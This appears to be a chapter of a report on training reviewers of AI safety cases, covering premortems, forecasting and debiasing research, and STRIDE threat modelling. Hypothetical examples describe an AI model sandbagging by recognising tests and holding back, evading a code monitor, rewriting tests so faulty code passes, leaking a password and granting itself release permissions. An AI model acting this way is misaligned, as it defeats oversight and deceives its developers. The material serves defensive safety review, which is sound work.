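People who recommend premortems often cite a figure of 30%. According to Klein's article, imagining that an event has already happened improves the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by that amount. Others repeat the claim, including *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), which omits "correctly" but still describes an improved ability.

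In 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published research in which they asked people to explain events, varying whether each event was certain or only possible and whether it was in the past or the future. Collins reports in *The premortem* that people gave about 30% more reasons when they imagined that the event had certainly happened. Certainty mattered more than when the event was set. Explanations of events presented as certain were also longer and relied more on specific episodes. A premortem may therefore be useful because the leader insists that the project has failed, not because people imagine themselves in the future.

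As Collins points out, the researchers counted the reasons but did not assess their quality, so Klein's word "correctly" goes beyond what they found. The difference matters for threat anticipation. Suppose a reviewer who is asked what could go wrong lists ten threats, six of them real. After a premortem, the reviewer lists the same ten and three more. If the three extra threats are real, recall rises and precision goes from 60% to 69%. If all three are imaginary, recall stays the same and precision falls to 46%. Both results would count as a 30% improvement by the 1989 measure.

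### Do premortems find real threats?

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), in *How to catch a black swan*, came closer to answering this question. According to Collins, they randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either the premortem or brainstorming. All the teams then had 45 minutes to find the risks in the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.

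A panel of senior academics scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique the team had used. The premortem teams produced significantly more risks that scored well on both. Because the plan was based on a historical project, the panel could also check which teams had named the serious risks that the original project team had missed. The premortem teams did better here too. This is the most relevant premortem experiment for reviewers of safety cases because it measured how well teams identified failures that really happened.

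This is a single experiment with only about 20 teams, and the reason for the advantage is unclear. In Klein's procedure, people write their lists alone before anyone speaks, whereas brainstorming usually starts with the face-to-face talk that Coulthart found makes people less creative. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from writing alone rather than from assuming that the project had failed. To separate the two, researchers would need a third set of teams that wrote alone about what might go wrong.

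Researchers at Michigan Technological University compared the premortem with a similar exercise in which people imagine the worst-case scenario. In one experiment, 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, and the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons the plan might fail and of solutions. In another, 82 people evaluated a complex plan that was new to them, and the premortem produced more reasons. The two methods produced different kinds of reasons in both experiments. A panel with time for two exercises might therefore find a wider range of problems by doing one of each, though nobody seems to have tested this with safety cases.

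### Why lower confidence is not the same as better calibration

In the best-known experiment on the premortem, reported in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic and measured their confidence in it. The five conditions included a premortem, listing the plan's pros and cons, listing only the cons, and critiquing the plan. Confidence fell about twice as much in the premortem group as in the groups that listed pros and cons or cons only. When the students went on to suggest solutions, confidence also recovered most in the premortem group.

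Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem*, later found a similar effect with a smaller task. They asked 53 students to imagine their university had suffered a possible security breach and had given everyone five days to change their email password. Students who imagined this plan had failed lost more confidence in it than students who imagined it had succeeded or who did an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, doing the premortem in a group rather than alone made no significant difference to confidence.

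Neither plan had a known outcome, so nobody can say whether the students had been too confident at the start. Psychologists have repeatedly found that imagining or explaining a hypothetical outcome makes people think it more likely. A premortem asks people to explain failure, so it should lower their confidence in good plans as well as bad ones.

The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), a guide to better decision-making, illustrates the problem with a team that is 90% sure a project will succeed. In a premortem, the team identifies ten plausible and serious risks, and its confidence drops to 70%. The guide presents this as an improvement in calibration, but the drop could just as easily make calibration worse. The table shows the average Brier score (lower is better) at each level of confidence.

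| Share of similar projects that succeed | Brier score at 90% confidence | Brier score at 70% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The drop to 70% helps only if fewer than 80% of such projects succeed. That may be a reasonable assumption in many organisations because, as the guide says, overconfidence is common. It would be a bad assumption for the intelligence analysts studied by Mandel and Barnes, who were already too cautious in their forecasts.

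A premortem may improve a reviewer's calibration without making them better at telling good safety cases from bad ones. If it takes 20 points off their confidence in every case, sound or flawed, their resolution is unchanged. A better experiment would give people some sound plans and some with planted flaws, and test whether a premortem lowers confidence more in the flawed ones. Neither Veinott and colleagues nor Keysor and colleagues could test this, because everyone in each experiment evaluated the same plan.

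Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, show what can happen when the right answers are known. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial course that included a personal version of the premortem. The analysts learned to make an estimate, assume it was wrong, explain why, and then adjust it. The test questions were about the populations of cities, and there were two kinds:

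- For some cities, the analysts gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true population. Averaged over both tests, only about 56% of these ranges did, so the analysts were badly overconfident. After the course their ranges were much better calibrated.
- Other questions asked whether a statement comparing two cities was true or false. Here the analysts were underconfident, with average confidence about 12 percentage points below their accuracy. After the course they were even more underconfident.

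If the analysts had become better at judging what they knew, their confidence should have fallen on the first kind of question and risen on the second. It seems to have fallen on both, and people who improved more on one kind were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made people less confident, and they name the premortem as one of the techniques that might lower even a well-calibrated person's confidence. But the experiment had no control group, and the premortem was only one of several techniques in the course, so its own effect is unknown.

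### Premortems before tasks with real results

In two other sets of experiments, people did a premortem and then carried out a real task. In *Premortem light* (2016), small teams of Army cadets at Michigan Technological University attempted six unfamiliar challenges on an outdoor course. Each team used a shortened premortem on half the challenges and its usual way of checking plans on the other half. With the premortem, the teams made better plans and fewer errors, and were less likely to fixate on one approach. They took no longer to finish the course.

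That early report covers 48 cadets. The final version, a 2017 master's thesis, covers 52 and again found fewer fouls and less fixation, with no change in the time teams spent planning or carrying out their plans. It is encouraging that the benefit appeared in what the cadets did and not only in how they felt. But the cadets were checking their own plans and could fix a weakness as soon as they saw it, whereas reviewers mainly give a verdict on other people's work. The experiment does not show whether a premortem would make that verdict more accurate.

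The other experiments are much larger. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022), in *Problems with Premortems*, ran three studies and a pilot with a total of 2,345 people recruited online:

| Task | Participants | Paid for good results? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting basketball playoffs | 937 | Yes |
| Making fantasy football predictions | 708 | Yes |
| Achieving a health goal | 615 | No |
| Solving anagrams (pilot) | 85 | Yes |

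Participants first made a prediction or set a goal. Some then imagined that they had done badly and listed at least two reasons why. Others imagined that they had done well, which the researchers called a "preparade". Depending on the study, a third group either imagined a result without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no exercise. Everyone then had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing a prediction.

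The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with the preparade. It also changed the kinds of reasons people gave. Those who imagined failure were more likely to blame things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, than their own skill or effort. These reasons may have been right, since luck decides some basketball games. But people who imagined success were more willing to credit themselves, which suggests a self-serving bias.

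The exercise did not affect whether people took action to improve their results. The cadets did perform better, but they worked in teams and could discuss what to change.

Gandhi and her co-authors describe the fall in confidence as a reduction in overconfidence. Basketball games and anagrams have definite results, so comparing each person's confidence with how well they did would test this. Their summary of the studies does not include that comparison, so it is unclear whether the premortem made anyone better calibrated. They presented the work at the Academy of Management's 2022 conference, where it won a prize, but no full journal article appears to have followed. In her May 2025 CV, Gandhi (2025) lists the studies under awards and talks, not under publications or working papers.

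### A premortem on a claim that a model is too weak to do harm

Suppose that a company wants to publish a small AI model for anyone to download. Its safety case claims that the model can't break into an organisation's computer network without human help. As evidence, testers had the model attack a simulated network 50 times, and it never got in. (The company and the numbers are invented.)

The leader of the review panel says: "It is a year from now. The model has broken into a hospital's network, and nobody was guiding it. Why did we get this wrong?" After the panel members each write alone for a few minutes, they might have a list like this.

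| Reason for the failure | What the panel needs in order to judge it |
|---|---|
| Fifty attempts were too few. | A short calculation |
| The simulated network was better defended than the hospital's. | Knowledge of how hospitals protect their networks |
| Somebody connected the model to better hacking tools. | Tests of the model with those tools |
| Somebody retrained the model on examples of successful attacks. | An experiment in which testers do the same |
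| The model recognised the tests and held back. | Tests designed to bring out hidden abilities |
| A fault in the testing software cut off the results of the model's commands, so it could not see what it was doing. | The full records of the test runs, and someone who can read them |

Any careful reader could think of the first three reasons. The first is also easy to check with the calculation used for the 400 escape runs in the miniature case. Here, the true success rate could be as high as about 5.8% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who let the model try 12 times would have about an even chance of getting in.

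The other reasons require more knowledge. A reviewer has to know that people who download a model can retrain it, and that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Hardly anyone would think of the fault in the testing software unless they had run similar tests. The premortem doesn't provide this knowledge, and a panel that lacks it might write only that "the tests weren't good enough", the kind of vague answer McDermott tells people to avoid.

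A panel like that might even be falsely reassured. Research on hindsight suggests that people respond to how easily reasons come to mind as well as to the reasons themselves. If reviewers struggle to think of ways the model could break into the hospital, they may take this as a sign that the model is safe, when they are struggling because they know too little about hacking.

The obvious remedy is to include someone who has run similar tests. The company's engineers could also hold a premortem, since one of them may have noticed the cut-off results and kept quiet, like the developers with the shortcut. But the findings of Gandhi and colleagues suggest that engineers who imagine their own safety case has failed may prefer to blame an unusually skilled attacker rather than admit that nobody read the test records. The leader could ask each engineer for at least one reason for the failure that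 involves the team's own work, although there is no evidence yet on whether this would help.

Suppose the panel was 90% confident in the claim before the premortem and is 70% confident afterwards. The panel should then turn each reason for doubt into a question for the company or a new test. If the records are complete, and the model still fails after testers retrain it and give it better tools, the panel has good grounds to raise its confidence again. Plausible replies from the company would justify much less of an increase. In the experiment by Veinott and colleagues, students regained confidence in the lockdown plan after merely thinking of solutions that nobody had tried, and a panel could make the same mistake.

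## Short courses in forecasting and in resisting bias

The commercial course that Kelly and Mandel tested made analysts less confident without making them better at judging what they knew. In a much larger set of experiments, a course of under an hour made people's forecasts more accurate for most of a year and helped them tell likely events from unlikely ones. But these forecasters regularly learned how their predictions had turned out, which reviewers of safety cases rarely do.

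### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began a tournament in which five university-based teams competed to forecast world events. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and ran experiments on them during the tournament. The questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 2012, had definite answers.

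*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the tournament. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned each volunteer to one of two 45-minute courses or to no course. They also randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone while seeing the spread of other people's forecasts, to join an online team, or to trade in a prediction market. Because the two assignments were independent, the researchers could measure the effect of training separately from the effect of teamwork. Everyone could revise a forecast until the question closed and could see their own Brier score. Volunteers were paid for taking part, whether or not their forecasts were right.

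One course taught "scenario" thinking, in which forecasters imagine more possible futures, draw decision trees and check that their probabilities add up to 100%. The other taught probability, mainly how to start from the base rate. For one tournament question, forecasters estimated the chance that a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian in the last four months of 2011. Such events had occurred in roughly 20% of four-month periods, so a trained forecaster would start near 20% and adjust for the news. The forecast should also fall as weeks pass without such a death. With one month left, the base rate implies about a 5% chance.

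The probability course also taught people to average estimates from polls, models and expert panels, and to watch for overconfidence, confirmation bias and neglect of base rates. In later years the researchers merged the two courses and added lessons on when to update a forecast and on how political leaders and institutions behave.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the results for all four years. The table shows results for people who worked alone, and its first-year training results are from the probability course.

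| Tournament year | Brier score without training | Brier score with training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 6 to 11%, which leaves out the 12% in the second year. The scores use an older version of the Brier score that, for a yes-or-no question, is double the version introduced earlier, so someone who always answered 50% would get 0.50. The first year's gain is roughly the difference between a well-calibrated forecaster who can say 70% about each question and one who can say 75%. The improvement is modest, but the training took less than an hour and its effect lasted for a tournament season of eight to ten months.

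Mellers and colleagues split the Brier scores into their parts and found that training improved both calibration and resolution. The evidence was stronger for resolution, since the improvement in calibration was only just statistically significant. A course that merely took 20 points off everyone's confidence would be expected to show a clearer improvement in calibration than in resolution, so the gain did not come only from greater caution.

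Chang and colleagues looked for the lessons that mattered most. In the final year, trained forecasters ticked a box to show which principle lay behind each explanation they wrote. Forecasts that relied on base rates scored best. The lessons about politics had no clear link with accuracy, and forecasts that used the lesson on "wildcards, accidents, and black swans", which is closest to a security mindset, had only average scores. Better forecasters may have been more likely to use base rates, so this doesn't prove that the base-rate lesson caused the gains. The result should still concern anyone designing a course for AI reviewers, because the most promising lesson depends on a record of similar cases, which new AI systems often lack.

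### Training compared with teamwork, practice and selection

Training was the cheapest of the project's methods but not the most powerful. Mellers and colleagues give average scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of each question's life. These are from the second year:

| Group | Brier score | Improvement on untrained individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.39 | |
| Trained, working alone | 0.36 | 8% |
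| Untrained, in a team | 0.32 | 18% |
| Trained, in a team | 0.28 | 28% |
| Superforecasters, in elite teams | 0.19 | 51% |

Team members shared news articles and criticised each other's reasons, and members who commented more tended to be more accurate. The researchers also taught team members how to explain their forecasts and offer constructive criticism, so the team effect includes the effect of this extra teaching.

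The "superforecasters" were the 60 best performers of the first year, about 2% of the total, whom the researchers grouped into five elite teams. If the 60 had mostly been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average the following year. Mellers et al. (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, report that this did not happen in either of two successive years, so some people are much better at forecasting than others. But the 51% can't all be due to picking talented people, because the superforecasters also had talented teammates and worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 on ordinary teams. To measure the effect of selection alone, the researchers would have had to leave some of the best performers in ordinary teams.

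This bears on the dispute over whether a security mindset is a talent or a skill, because in forecasting both talent and training helped. People with higher scores on tests of reasoning and numeracy made better forecasts, and after the first year Chang and colleagues found no sign that training helped them more or less than it helped others. The tournament also suggests an answer to the worry in Yudkowsky's dialogue that people without the talent cannot recognise it in others. An organiser who knew nothing about geopolitics could have found the superforecasters by sorting a list of scores. A company could do the same with reviewers, but it would need many scored judgements; Good Judgment's first-year ranking used 85 resolved questions.

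The evidence on practice is more mixed. Forecasters who returned for another year without training did no better than untrained newcomers, so months of making predictions and seeing their scores were not enough by themselves. But people who revised their forecasts on a question tended to be more accurate. In the first and third years, part of the benefit of training seems to have come from encouraging these revisions.

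Everyone in the tournament received feedback, so the experiments show only what a course adds to it. Mellers and colleagues think the feedback mattered, and they compare their forecasters with meteorologists and expert bridge players, who are also well calibrated and also get prompt, unambiguous results. Chang and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which feedback improved both calibration and resolution. It is an open question whether an hour of training on base rates would help a reviewer who never finds out who was right.

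### Correcting a bias once you know its direction

An organisation that has kept score can also correct its people's forecasts without training anyone. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit, whose analysts had put a number on each one. The analysts were very good. In 94% of cases the event happened when they had called it more likely than not, or failed to happen when they had called it unlikely. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, their Brier score splits like this:

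0.074 = 0.240 (uncertainty) − 0.182 (resolution) + 0.016 (miscalibration)

Most of the miscalibration was underconfidence, and it was worse on questions that were harder or more important to policymakers. A Policy Options magazine article on the findings attributes this to pressure on analysts to get important judgments right. A reviewer whose approval could release a dangerous system might feel the same pressure.

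Mandel and Barnes corrected the forecasts with a formula that pushes each probability f away from 50%:

corrected probability = fᵃ ÷ (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

With a = 1 the probabilities don't change, and larger values move them further from 50%. The best fit, a = 2.2, turns 75% into 92%. It reduced the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. A simple conversion table that replaced 60% with 75%, 75% with 90%, and so on did almost as well, reducing the gap to 4.6 points.

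Mandel and Barnes chose the value of the parameter *a* using the same forecasts they used to measure the improvement, so the correction would probably work less well on new ones. The conversion table also turns 90% into 100%. That did little harm to the average score in this sample, but in a safety review it would turn "probably safe" into "certainly safe". The correction also leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged, so it can't help a reviewer who has confused a dangerous system with a safe one.

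The Canadian formula would also backfire on overconfident people, who are easy to find. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected more than 60,000 probability judgements from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO member and partner countries. When they said that a statement had a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 58% of the time, and 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer. The formula would turn their 90% into 99%, and their Brier score on those statements would worsen from 0.35 to 0.41.

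The officials in Friedman's study gave quick answers to a survey, whereas the Canadian forecasts came from finished reports. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up by Mandel and Barnes, examined another 2,013 forecasts expressed in words such as "likely" and again found underconfidence. So a reviewer's first reaction to a safety case may be too confident and the final report not confident enough. A company needs its own record of its reviewers' judgments, because it can't use a correction worked out for another profession, or even for another stage of the same review.

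Friedman also found that two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence. When a group is this overconfident, almost anything that makes people less certain will improve their scores. The result is a good reason to give such a lesson to people who have never had their confidence measured, but it doesn't show that the officials became better at telling true statements from false ones.

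### How skilled forecasters did on AI

Skill at geopolitical forecasting did not carry over well to questions about AI. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, October 2026). Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

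Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most, but some still fell far short. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had already scored 40% by the end of 2025, and reached 94% in September 2026. He gives two reasons for his early errors. After progress sped up in 2024, he placed his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the scale of the benchmarks, on which going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

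A course on base rates could encourage his first mistake. "Start from what has usually happened" is good advice when the world is fairly stable. When the pace of change has just shifted, the forecaster has to decide which stretch of the past is similar, and that takes knowledge of the field. Experts can get this wrong too. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers predicted when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026.

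Todd's comparison is weaker evidence about training than the tournament, because nobody randomly assigned people to a course and then tested them on AI. Training might still have made the forecasters less wrong than they would otherwise have been. Ten bad forecasts may also reflect one misjudgement, because forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue will all be too low if AI improves faster than expected. The same forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP.

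For safety reviews, though, the direction of the error matters, because a reviewer who expects slow progress will be too ready to believe that a model is too weak to do serious harm, or that it will remain so after users give it better tools. On this evidence, a panel of excellent general forecasters would need to include people who follow AI closely and to check its predictions against events every few months.

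### A business case modelled on the Challenger launch

Forecasting courses teach people to put numbers on uncertainty. Another kind of course targets confirmation bias. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments in which people either played a computer game or watched a video about biases that matter in intelligence analysis. A single session had medium to large effects. The game worked better than the video, and some of its benefit was still measurable up to three months later. But the tests used scales that measured the same biases the game had taught people about, and critics of such training had long argued that it fails when nobody reminds people to watch for bias.

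*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested this objection at HEC Paris, a business school. Students could sign up for a free session with the game, in which they play amateur detectives looking for a missing neighbour. After each episode, players learn about confirmation bias and two other biases, see where they fell for them, and do practice problems. In one problem, a cake made with honey instead of sugar, and with two other substitutions, has turned out well. Players learn to test whether the honey was responsible by baking another cake without it and keeping the other changes the same. The session took 80 to 100 minutes.

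In a separate class, with a different teacher, the same students worked on a business case about a racing team. Nobody told them it was connected to the game. Each student had to decide whether the team should start a race or withdraw. The potential winnings favoured racing, but the engine had failed in some earlier races and the day was unusually cold. The case is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on a cold morning in January 1986, which led to the deaths of its seven crew members.

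Students can see the danger only if they compare a graph of the races in which the engine failed with a graph of the races in which it didn't. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the engine failed three times in cold weather and three times in warm weather. The first graph would suggest that temperature doesn't matter, and a student who wants to race could stop there. But if the team had run only three cold races and 20 warm ones, the engine failed in every cold race and in only 15% of the warm ones.

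Reviewers of safety cases can make the same mistake. In the miniature case, the monitor flagged 97 of 100 pieces of harmful code, and a reviewer might read the three it missed, find nothing alarming in them and move on. But if those three were the only ones in which the harmful code was spread over several files, the monitor caught none of the code of that kind. The reviewer would have to look at the 97 flagged pieces to see this. As in the racing case, the developer also wants to go ahead, and the loss from delay is certain while the harm is only possible.

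Of the 182 students who had played the game before they saw the case, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not yet played it. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* describes this as a reduction of 29%, but the reduction is 19%, which is the figure now in the abstract on the Association for Psychological Science's website. The game seems to have changed the decision of about 13 students in every 100, and most of those who played it still chose to race.

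Sellier and colleagues did not assign the students at random. Whether a student counted as trained depended on which session they had booked, and people who book early may be more careful to begin with. The trained students scored higher on a short test of whether people check their intuitive answers, though the game itself may have caused this. The effect remained after the researchers took these scores and the students' grades into account. They also compared only students who had played the game within three days before or after the case, who should have been more alike. In that group, 48.0% of the trained students and 72.7% of the untrained chose to race. This makes self-selection a less likely explanation, but the result is still harder to interpret than one from random assignment.

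How long the effect lasts is also uncertain. Among students who had played the game within the previous 11 days, 56.8% raced, compared with 63.2% of those who had played it about six or seven weeks earlier. The difference was not statistically significant, but the later group had only 57 people, so the benefit may still have been fading.

Trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07. They did not write significantly more arguments against it or make more use of the temperature data. The course seems to have made racing less appealing without helping students notice the danger. That effect would help a reviewer resist a persuasive safety case, but not anticipate threats.

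As in the premortem experiments, everyone judged the same plan. Withdrawing was the right answer, so the game may just have made students more cautious. Sellier and colleagues point out that the trained students' lower confidence did not explain the result. This only partly answers the objection, because a student can be confident in an overcautious choice. A second version of the case, in which the engine had failed only in hot weather and the team should race, would have settled the matter. If the trained students had chosen to race more often than the untrained ones in that version, it would have shown that they had learned to read the evidence.

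### Bias training in medicine

Doctors also have to avoid settling on the first explanation that fits, and medical schools have tried to teach this. One method is the "cognitive forcing strategy", in which doctors learn to recognise situations where intuition often fails and deliberately switch to slower, more analytical reasoning. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes the results as mixed. Sherbino and colleagues found in 2014 that training in these strategies did not reduce medical students' errors in diagnosing cases on a computer. But in a randomised trial by Jenkins, mental health professionals who learned about particular errors in diagnosing bipolar disorder in children made fewer mistakes.

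The difference may come from how closely the lesson matched the test. Jenkins taught people about specific errors in diagnosing one condition, then tested them on written cases designed to provoke such errors. A general instruction to slow down and think harder is less useful to a student who doesn't know which other diseases could cause the symptoms. The same could be true of a reviewer who has learned to distrust a clean test result but doesn't know that a model can behave differently when it recognises a test. But these are only two studies, and they differed in other ways, including how experienced the participants were.

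There is little research in this area. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* found 13 suitable studies. Only five concerned errors of reasoning (the others were about prejudice), and only one of the 13 was a randomised trial.

A longer course may do better. Bishop et al. (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, tested a full college class and found large reductions in some biases that lasted at least 16 months. Such a class takes far more time than a 90-minute game, but it would be a small part of an auditor's professional education. It might not improve verdicts on unfamiliar technical arguments, since scoring well on tests of bias did not guarantee good decisions in Paris.

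### Why reviewers get so little feedback

Forecasters in the tournament waited about three months, on average, for a question to close. Reviewers may wait far longer to learn whether their estimates were right, even for harms that are not very rare. Suppose one reviewer puts the chance of a serious incident at 1% per system per year and another puts it at 5%. They watch ten systems for a year and see no incidents. The chance of that is 90% if the first reviewer is right and 60% if the second is, so the result is only weak evidence for the first. The record would favour the first reviewer by 20 to 1 only after about 73 system-years without an incident. With ten systems that would take more than seven years, and most of them would be obsolete by then.

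Reviews also affect what happens next. If a reviewer rejects a safety case and the company keeps the system off the market, nobody finds out whether it would have done harm. If the reviewer approves it subject to better monitoring, a year without incidents might mean that the system was safe or that the monitoring worked. Mandel and Barnes note a similar problem with doctors, who are unlikely to question a prediction when the patient recovers. Intelligence analysts are better placed to learn because they do not make the policy decisions that follow their forecasts.

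Even when the outcome is known, people can draw the wrong lesson from it. On the question about the China seas, the best forecasters began near the base rate of 20% and lowered their estimates as the weeks went by. Then, on 11 December 2011, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which made the answer yes. Trained teams scored worse on this question (1.44) than untrained people working alone (1.31). These scores correspond to steady forecasts of about 15% and 19%. The trained teams may not have reasoned badly, because events with a 15% chance still happen about one time in seven. Only a long run of questions can show whether a forecaster gives such events the right odds.

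Even in a forecasting tournament with plenty of feedback, people were worst calibrated when they said they were 100% sure. They were right only about 70% of the time when they said this soon after a question opened, and about 90% of the time when it was close to resolving. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to people who failed to update. Even so, the result gives little reason to trust anyone's unaided feeling that a catastrophe has a one-in-ten-million chance of happening.

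Institutions cause some of the shortage of feedback, and that part could be fixed. Mandel and Barnes explain that intelligence agencies seldom score their forecasts because analysts rarely give numbers, nobody routinely records the outcomes, and some people may be nervous about what the scores would show. Friedman found that every group of officials he tested considered this kind of feedback new, although he could collect the data with a short survey. AI companies and auditors could start by recording numerical predictions of next month's test results.

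These predictions also need precise wording. Even in the unusually careful Canadian unit, about 20% of the numerical forecasts were too vague for anyone to say clearly whether they had come true. "The monitor will prove reliable" would also be too vague, but "The monitor will flag at least 90 of the 100 pieces of harmful code that a second team writes by 1 March" can be scored on 1 March.

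## Threat modelling and security courses

Unlike a prediction, a reviewer's list of threats can be scored the same day if somebody already knows the system's weaknesses. Experiments in software security have done this with threat modelling, a structured search for the ways somebody could harm or misuse a system, and they are the most direct evidence on threat anticipation. Students who learned the best-known method could name real threats, but they often missed a large share of those on the researchers' list. None of the experiments included a similar group who had not learned a method, so it is unclear how much the teaching added.

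### How STRIDE works

Microsoft developed the best-known method, STRIDE, whose name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015), in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, describe four steps:

1. Draw a data flow diagram. It shows external entities (people and outside systems), processes (running programs), data stores, and the data flows between them. Write down the security assumptions too, such as whether users have to log in.
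2. Look up which of the six kinds of threat apply to each type of element.
3. For each combination, go through a checklist of specific threats and keep those that are possible under the assumptions.
4. Describe each threat and how to prevent or detect it.

In the miniature safety case, a company wants an AI agent to work on its internal code. A simple diagram might have two external entities (the engineer who gives the agent its tasks and the server that supplies an outside software library), two processes (the agent and the monitor) and one data store (the company's code). Four data flows would connect them: engineer to agent, agent to code, code to monitor, and agent to library server.

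| Kind of threat | Elements to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (pretending to be someone else) | External entities, processes | Someone with a stolen login gives the agent instructions. |
| Tampering (changing data or programs without permission) | Processes, data stores, data flows | The agent rewrites a test so that its faulty code passes. |
| Repudiation (being able to deny an action) | External entities, processes | An engineer denies having told the agent to skip a check, and there is no log. |
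| Information disclosure (revealing private data) | Processes, data stores, data flows | The agent copies a password into a request to the library server. |
| Denial of service (making something unavailable) | Processes, data stores, data flows | The agent submits so much code that the monitor stops working. |
| Elevation of privilege (gaining access that the rules forbid) | Processes | The agent gives itself permission to release products. |

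Even this small diagram produces 31 combinations to check. One of them, "information disclosure" for the flow from the agent to the library server, leads to the leaked password, a threat that neither sub-claim in the safety case covers. A reviewer could find it by patiently working through the combinations, without any sudden insight.

STRIDE would help less with the defeater, the possibility that the agent recognised the escape runs as tests and held back. The tests are not part of the running system, so they do not appear in the diagram. A reviewer could draw a second diagram of the testing and look for information that the test environment leaks to the agent, but would first have to realise that the testing needed a diagram. None of the experiments below applied STRIDE to a safety argument.

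### What students found and what they missed

Scandariato and colleagues taught STRIDE to 57 master's students over three years. The students had three two-and-a-half-hour lectures and a four-hour lab, then about ten days to finish the work in teams of about four. Most practitioners at Microsoft reportedly had no more than two hours of training.

The teams analysed a system for publishing digital newspapers. To make an answer key, two of the researchers went through STRIDE's checklists and decided which threats applied. In the first two years, the average team named 21 real threats and five false ones, and missed 39. Average precision was 81% and average recall was 36%. In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system that already had some security controls. Their average precision was 76% and their average recall was 31%.

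The teams' results varied widely. One of the first ten teams found 53 real threats and missed two, but it also listed 15 false ones. Another found eight and missed 52. Without the two best teams, average recall drops to about 25%.

Scandariato and colleagues thought the students' recall was low because the number of possible threats had overwhelmed them. The checklist for denial of service alone has 20 items. The students had the checklists in front of them, so a lack of imagination was not the main cause. The scoring penalised originality, because a threat counted as real only if it matched an item on a checklist, and a student who thought of a real danger that Microsoft had left out would have lowered the team's precision. The experiment therefore measured thoroughness, which reviewers need, but not the ability to notice threats that nobody has written down.

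The students seemed unaware of how much they had missed. A reviewer could easily feel competent for the same reason, if a developer confirms that 21 of their 26 objections are valid and nobody mentions 39 other valid objections that the reviewer missed. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder also tended to find more threats (a correlation of .81), whereas teams that spent more time did not. A course could make use of this by asking trainees to estimate how many threats they have missed before showing them the answer key.

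The researchers looked at the two categories with the most missed threats and found no threat that the teams regularly forgot, which suggests that different teams missed different things. If three teams each found a random 36% of the threats, their combined list would contain about 74% of them. Even if no two teams made the same false claim, about three-quarters of the combined list would be real threats. Actual teams' lists would overlap more than random ones, since some threats are easier to think of than others, but a review panel that pooled separate lists should still find considerably more threats than a single team.

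In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, Tuma and Scandariato (2018) tested whether the order of the search matters. They randomly assigned 110 master's students, in 27 teams, to one of two versions of STRIDE. In the "per element" version, analysts check each item in the diagram separately. In the "per interaction" version, they check pairs of items and the data flow that connects them, such as a sensor sending readings to a smart-home hub. All teams had four hours of lectures, then a four-hour session to analyse a home monitoring system.

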